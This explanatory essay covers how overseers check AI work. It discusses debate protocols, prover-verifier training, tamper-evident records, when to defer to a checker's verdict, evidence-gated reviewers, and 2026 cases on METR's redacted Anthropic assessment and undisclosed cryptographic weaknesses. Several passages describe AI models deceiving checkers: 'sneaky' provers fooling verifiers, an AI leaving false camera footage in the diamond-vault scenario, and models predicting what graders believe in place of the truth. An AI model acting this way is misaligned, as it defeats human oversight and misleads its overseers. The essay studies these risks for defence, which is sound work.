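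Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a soundness result and a completeness result. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that does well on average and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims add up to only a modest doubt about its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do. If each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors are linked in the worst possible way. But if a conclusion needs 50 subclaims all to be true, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion, so Bob could defeat the argument even if every subclaim were true.

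Requiring stable arguments is a serious restriction, because Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can also depend on many steps all being right. If Alice can't find a stable version of her argument, the procedure rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this deliberately, since an overseer who can't tell true arguments from false ones is usually safer rejecting both.

The computation Bob's strategy requires also rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each step. The bound on it contains a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time. The original definition of stability was flawed, and a July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem. These results are theoretical, and no one has yet shown that training would lead real models to play these strategies.

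### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with school-level mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a larger model alongside a small verifier that judged its solutions. The larger model had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier learned from both kinds of solution.

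As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the training had used only an AI verifier, but they judged the sneaky ones less accurately. The same training process can therefore teach a model to write clearly for a checker or to deceive one. In this experiment the developer controls which role the model plays, but an overseer of a deployed model may not know whether it is being helpful or sneaky.

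Later work replaces the trained verifier with a fixed one that people specify by hand. In the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues (2025), as described by Zhang and colleagues, a model learns to prove each of its answers to this verifier. The verifier must reject false answers from any prover. Training affects only how often the model can prove its true answers, so a badly trained model is less useful but no more able to get a false answer accepted. The method works only for tasks that already have such a verifier, which excludes most questions that call for human judgement.

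### Records that the AI can change

An overseer who checks evidence usually assumes that the AI couldn't have altered it. The conference organiser, for example, compares the AI's answers with a list of when each speaker is available. If the AI can edit that list, a schedule full of conflicts could pass every check. Automated judges face the same problem when they test an agent's work against files the agent made.

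There are good ways to stop someone from changing a record after the fact. The checkers of the Riemann proof worked on an exported copy that couldn't run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. Sutherland published a hash of this copy, a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. Dozens of people compiled the original code themselves and got the same export. In some of Chen and colleagues' interactive proofs, the AI must send a similar string for its record of questions and answers before it learns which entries the verifier will inspect, which makes it harder to rewrite the record to suit the inspection.

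A hash can't show that a record was accurate in the first place. A camera recording, for example, is useful only if it shows what happened in the room. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, because the proof itself is what people need to check.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond, which people watch through a camera. If the AI carries out a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a false picture in front of the camera, the footage will look perfect however carefully people watch it. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to train it to tell people what it knows.

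The obvious method is to ask the AI questions about the vault and reward it for correct answers. But an AI could score well either by reporting what it knows about the diamond or by predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. Both strategies give the same answer whenever the footage is accurate. If someone has tampered with the camera, the answers differ, and the graders would reward the wrong one.

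More cameras would make tampering harder, though a sufficiently capable AI might tamper with them all. People could also stage some thefts, fake footage showing the diamond still in place, and reward the AI for reporting that the diamond was missing. This would penalise an AI that only described what the camera showed. But an AI that had learned to predict its graders' beliefs could still pass if it could tell that the graders had staged the theft.

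## When the overseer must rely on a verdict

Sometimes an overseer can't use the evidence even though nobody has tampered with it. It may be secret, run to thousands of pages, or make sense only to someone with years of training. The overseer then has to decide how far to rely on someone else's verdict.

### Why a layperson might do better by deferring

Reading the evidence can make an overseer less accurate, even one who has some ability to spot mistakes. Suppose a checker approves 1,000 outputs and is right about 900 of them. A lay overseer reads the evidence for each output and overrules the checker whenever the approval seems wrong. The overseer catches 40 of the 100 mistakes but also overrules 90 correct approvals. That leaves 850 right decisions, 50 fewer than if the overseer had accepted every verdict without reading the evidence.

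This layperson is four times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. For overruling to raise accuracy, that ratio must exceed 9 if the checker is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. A layperson therefore has a harder time improving on a better checker. Overruling the 90% checker might still be worthwhile if bad approvals do more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongful rejections.

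Some of the earlier experiments also support this. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the best arrangement was to accept the assistant's verdict whenever the assistant was confident. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers would have done just as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended deference by arguing that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layperson could never understand the expert's evidence, contrary to the common view that a rational person believes a claim only if they have evidence for it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

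Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper on the lifetime of charmed particles that had 99 authors. No single author had all the evidence for the result or all the skills needed to produce it. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

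His argument still requires a good reason to think the expert is reliable. A patient can get one from a doctor's training and licence, but a new AI system may have nothing comparable.

### Educating a court

Courts have long faced a similar choice between learning from an expert witness and deferring to the expert's opinion. In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller favoured education over deference, because a trial is supposed to rest on the judge's or jury's own understanding of the evidence.

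Suppose an engineer testifies that a balcony fell because its bolts had rusted. A jury that defers accepts this because the engineer is qualified. If the engineer instead explains how rust weakens a bolt and shows photographs, a juror may notice that the photographs cover only four of the twelve bolts. The jury can also connect the explanation with testimony the engineer may never have heard, such as a neighbour's account of builders removing a support.

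But some subjects take years to learn, and a half-taught jury might side with the better teacher. Deferring to an expert avoids this problem, but when each side hires its own expert, the jury can't defer to both.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Alvin Goldman addressed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't assess the question directly. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that the novice might still use:

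- The experts' arguments. The novice may not understand the premises but can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Other people's assessments of the experts' competence, including degrees and professional accreditation.
- The experts' interests and biases.
- The experts' track records.

Fluent replies and agreement among experts can both mislead the overseer. An expert who replies quickly and smoothly may just be a practised debater, and a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. Agreement adds no evidence if the other experts would have repeated whatever their leader told them.

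Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them because some claims that they can't judge when an expert makes them become easy to check later. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will reach their town, but on the day, anyone there can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An astronomer with many such successes has earned some trust on questions that the novice will never be able to check.

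### What can back up a verdict

A track record has to be long to rule out rare errors. A checker that is wrong 3% of the time has almost a 5% chance of getting 100 verdicts in a row right. An overseer would need about 3,000 verdicts without a mistake to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence. The past cases also have to resemble the new one. A model that has reviewed thousands of short programs correctly may do badly on a large one, and its successor starts without a record.

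If confidence scores are well calibrated, the overseer can use them to decide how much weight to give each verdict. But the overseer can confirm that calibration only by comparing past scores with what turned out to be true.

Penalties can give a checker a reason to report its real confidence. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, as in the Brier score. A checker that thinks an output is 70% likely to be acceptable expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Exaggerating therefore leaves the checker worse off on average, unless it has something to gain from the decision itself.

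When an overseer must rely on a checker's verdict, the expected penalty for lying has to exceed the gain. Suppose a false approval is worth $10,000 to the checker, and auditors catch one false approval in 20. The fine then has to exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable. If the checker is an AI system, its developer or operator must be able to pay that fine.

All these safeguards require someone to learn the truth in at least some cases. An overseer can defer to a checker's verdicts in most cases if auditors inspect the evidence in a few, or if later events reveal some of the correct answers. If neither happens, a checker could be wrong for years and still be trusted.

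#### When several checkers agree

An overseer might also ask more than one checker. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five, it is right 94.2% of the time. But if the checkers all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one checker alone.

Partial dependence gives an accuracy in between. If the three rely on the same source for half the questions and work independently on the rest, their majority is right 84.8% of the time.

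The overseer can't tell from the votes whether the checkers' errors are independent or shared. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and both possible answers are equally likely at the outset, a unanimous verdict has a 98.5% chance of being right when their errors are independent, but only an 80% chance when they share all their errors. Three copies of one model could easily be closer to sharing all their errors, so their agreement may be little more informative than a single answer.

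Majority voting lowers accuracy when checkers are usually wrong. If three independent checkers each have a 40% chance of getting a misleading question right, the majority has only a 35% chance.

### Limiting what a verdict can change

Developers can also reduce the harm from bad verdicts by restricting what a reviewer can do with them. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested such a restriction on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

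In the main test, a reviewer saw a proposal to adopt one of seven policies. An acceptable policy had to stay within a limit that protected one party, and the best policy was the acceptable one that suited everyone most. Ali supplied 96 proposals for the best policy, 96 for policies that broke the limit, and 96 for policies that stayed within it but were not the best. The reviewer assessed each proposal and recommended a policy.

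Ali then applied two rules to the same reviews. Under the first, the reviewer could freely overrule the proposal, so its recommendation always took effect. Under the second, which Ali calls an evidence gate, a change took effect only if the reviewer also produced a valid record. This record, a simple certificate, had to show that the proposal broke the limit and that the replacement didn't, and software checked it against the data.

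A second test used public projects, with a fixed budget and a minimum level of coverage for a protected group. The table gives the results for both, with 96 proposals behind each figure:

| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled by a free reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled with the gate | Improvements the gate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
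| Projects, Qwen | 57 | 0 | 49 |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

The gate hardly affected the repair of proposals that broke a limit. In one of the four comparisons, two fewer repairs reached the best option with the gate, and in the other three it made no difference.

The zeros follow from the rule, since a reviewer can't produce a valid record of a violation that didn't happen. For the same reason, the gate blocks every improvement to an acceptable proposal. The experiment measures how much each effect matters. On the policy tasks, free reviewers did far more harm than good to acceptable proposals. On the projects, Mistral improved 84 of the 96 proposals that could be improved, so the gate would lead to the best choice more often there only if more than 68% of the acceptable proposals were already the best.

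Reviewers might have overruled proposals so often because their form always required a recommendation. Ali therefore let them explicitly choose to keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else, and tested this on 48 tasks. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit and all 48 that could be improved. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model referred any cases.

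When the models wrote their own policy proposals, free review by Qwen fixed two and spoiled seven, while gated review fixed one and spoiled none. Free review by Mistral fixed six and spoiled four, and the gate blocked all ten changes. The better rule therefore depended on the reviewer, even on the same tasks.

These small models chose from tables, and software could check every limit. But software couldn't check many real objections, such as "this plan is unwise", against any record. Ali suggests letting reviewers act alone on provable violations and sending other changes to a person or a vote, but hasn't tested this.

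### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Two cases from late 2026 show what outsiders can do when an organisation withholds the evidence. In one, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its conclusions on 5 November.

METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and parts of Anthropic's analysis, and interviewed about 15 employees. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

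Readers got much less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted material. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

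A reader can't infer much from the redactions alone. In Milgrom's model, a buyer assumes the worst about whatever a salesman hides, because the salesman has no other reason to hide it. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to withhold details of whatever was working best, so the missing evidence might strengthen METR's conclusion or weaken it.

#### How much the missing detail can matter

An earlier report shows what a short verdict can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with that number but also with 1.3. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks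 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In September, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She accepts that readers must still trust evaluators not to lie.

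#### Whether to trust the evaluator

Goldman's sources give mixed evidence about METR. It has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so METR's conclusion doesn't look like one it set out to confirm.

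METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's finding is therefore less independent of Anthropic than an ordinary financial audit would have to be, though none of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

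An outsider could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, because part of the benchmark analysis is public. The size of the speed-up is less certain. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other analyses of it give 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. "About twice as fast" is therefore best read as the judgement of informed people who saw more than the public did.

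Two further conclusions deserve less confidence. METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the share. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers have little way to check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The case for secrecy is stronger when publishing the evidence would help attackers. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant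 encryption.

By then, the American and British governments had already confirmed that there was a discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported the American announcement of 2 December, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported the British confirmation the next day. Together, these accounts show how differently placed the parties were:

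| Party | What they had to go on | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods | The weaknesses are mathematical, and the newer standards don't share them |
| US agencies | Reports from the companies | Discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Information from its US partner through classified channels | The discovery is new and valid, and concerns algorithms now in use |
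| The public | These statements | |

The British agency didn't name the companies and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two days later, the companies said that the American announcement referred to their findings.

These four verdicts aren't independent, because the American agencies learned of the weaknesses from the companies, and Britain learned from the Americans. Government cryptographers could have tested the mathematics themselves, which would make their agreement much more valuable, but Martin doesn't say whether the British did so or relied on an American assessment. The two companies did work separately, but they don't disclose whether they found the same weakness.

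The parties' actions are also evidence. Both companies brought forward their move to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step they would be unlikely to take if they didn't believe in the discovery. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up too. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, which fits its view that there is no immediate threat.

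An outsider could therefore reasonably believe that the weaknesses are real, but couldn't tell which algorithms are affected or whether an attack would take an afternoon or years of computing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complains that the experts who could explain the discovery are staying quiet. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that, before the companies' statement, outside experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms.

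For that decision, the verdict is almost enough, because moving to the newer standards made sense before the discovery and still makes sense whichever older algorithm is weak. A company that can replace only a few of its systems this year needs more than the verdict, because it has to know which systems are exposed.

People can sometimes give evidence that a method works while keeping the method secret. Someone who can forge digital signatures could prove it by signing a message that a sceptic chose, without explaining how. But the forgery would reveal which signature scheme was vulnerable. A safer option would be to publish a hash of the full technical report now and the report itself once people have replaced the vulnerable systems. That would prove nothing today, but cryptographers could later judge whether the original report supported what the companies had said.
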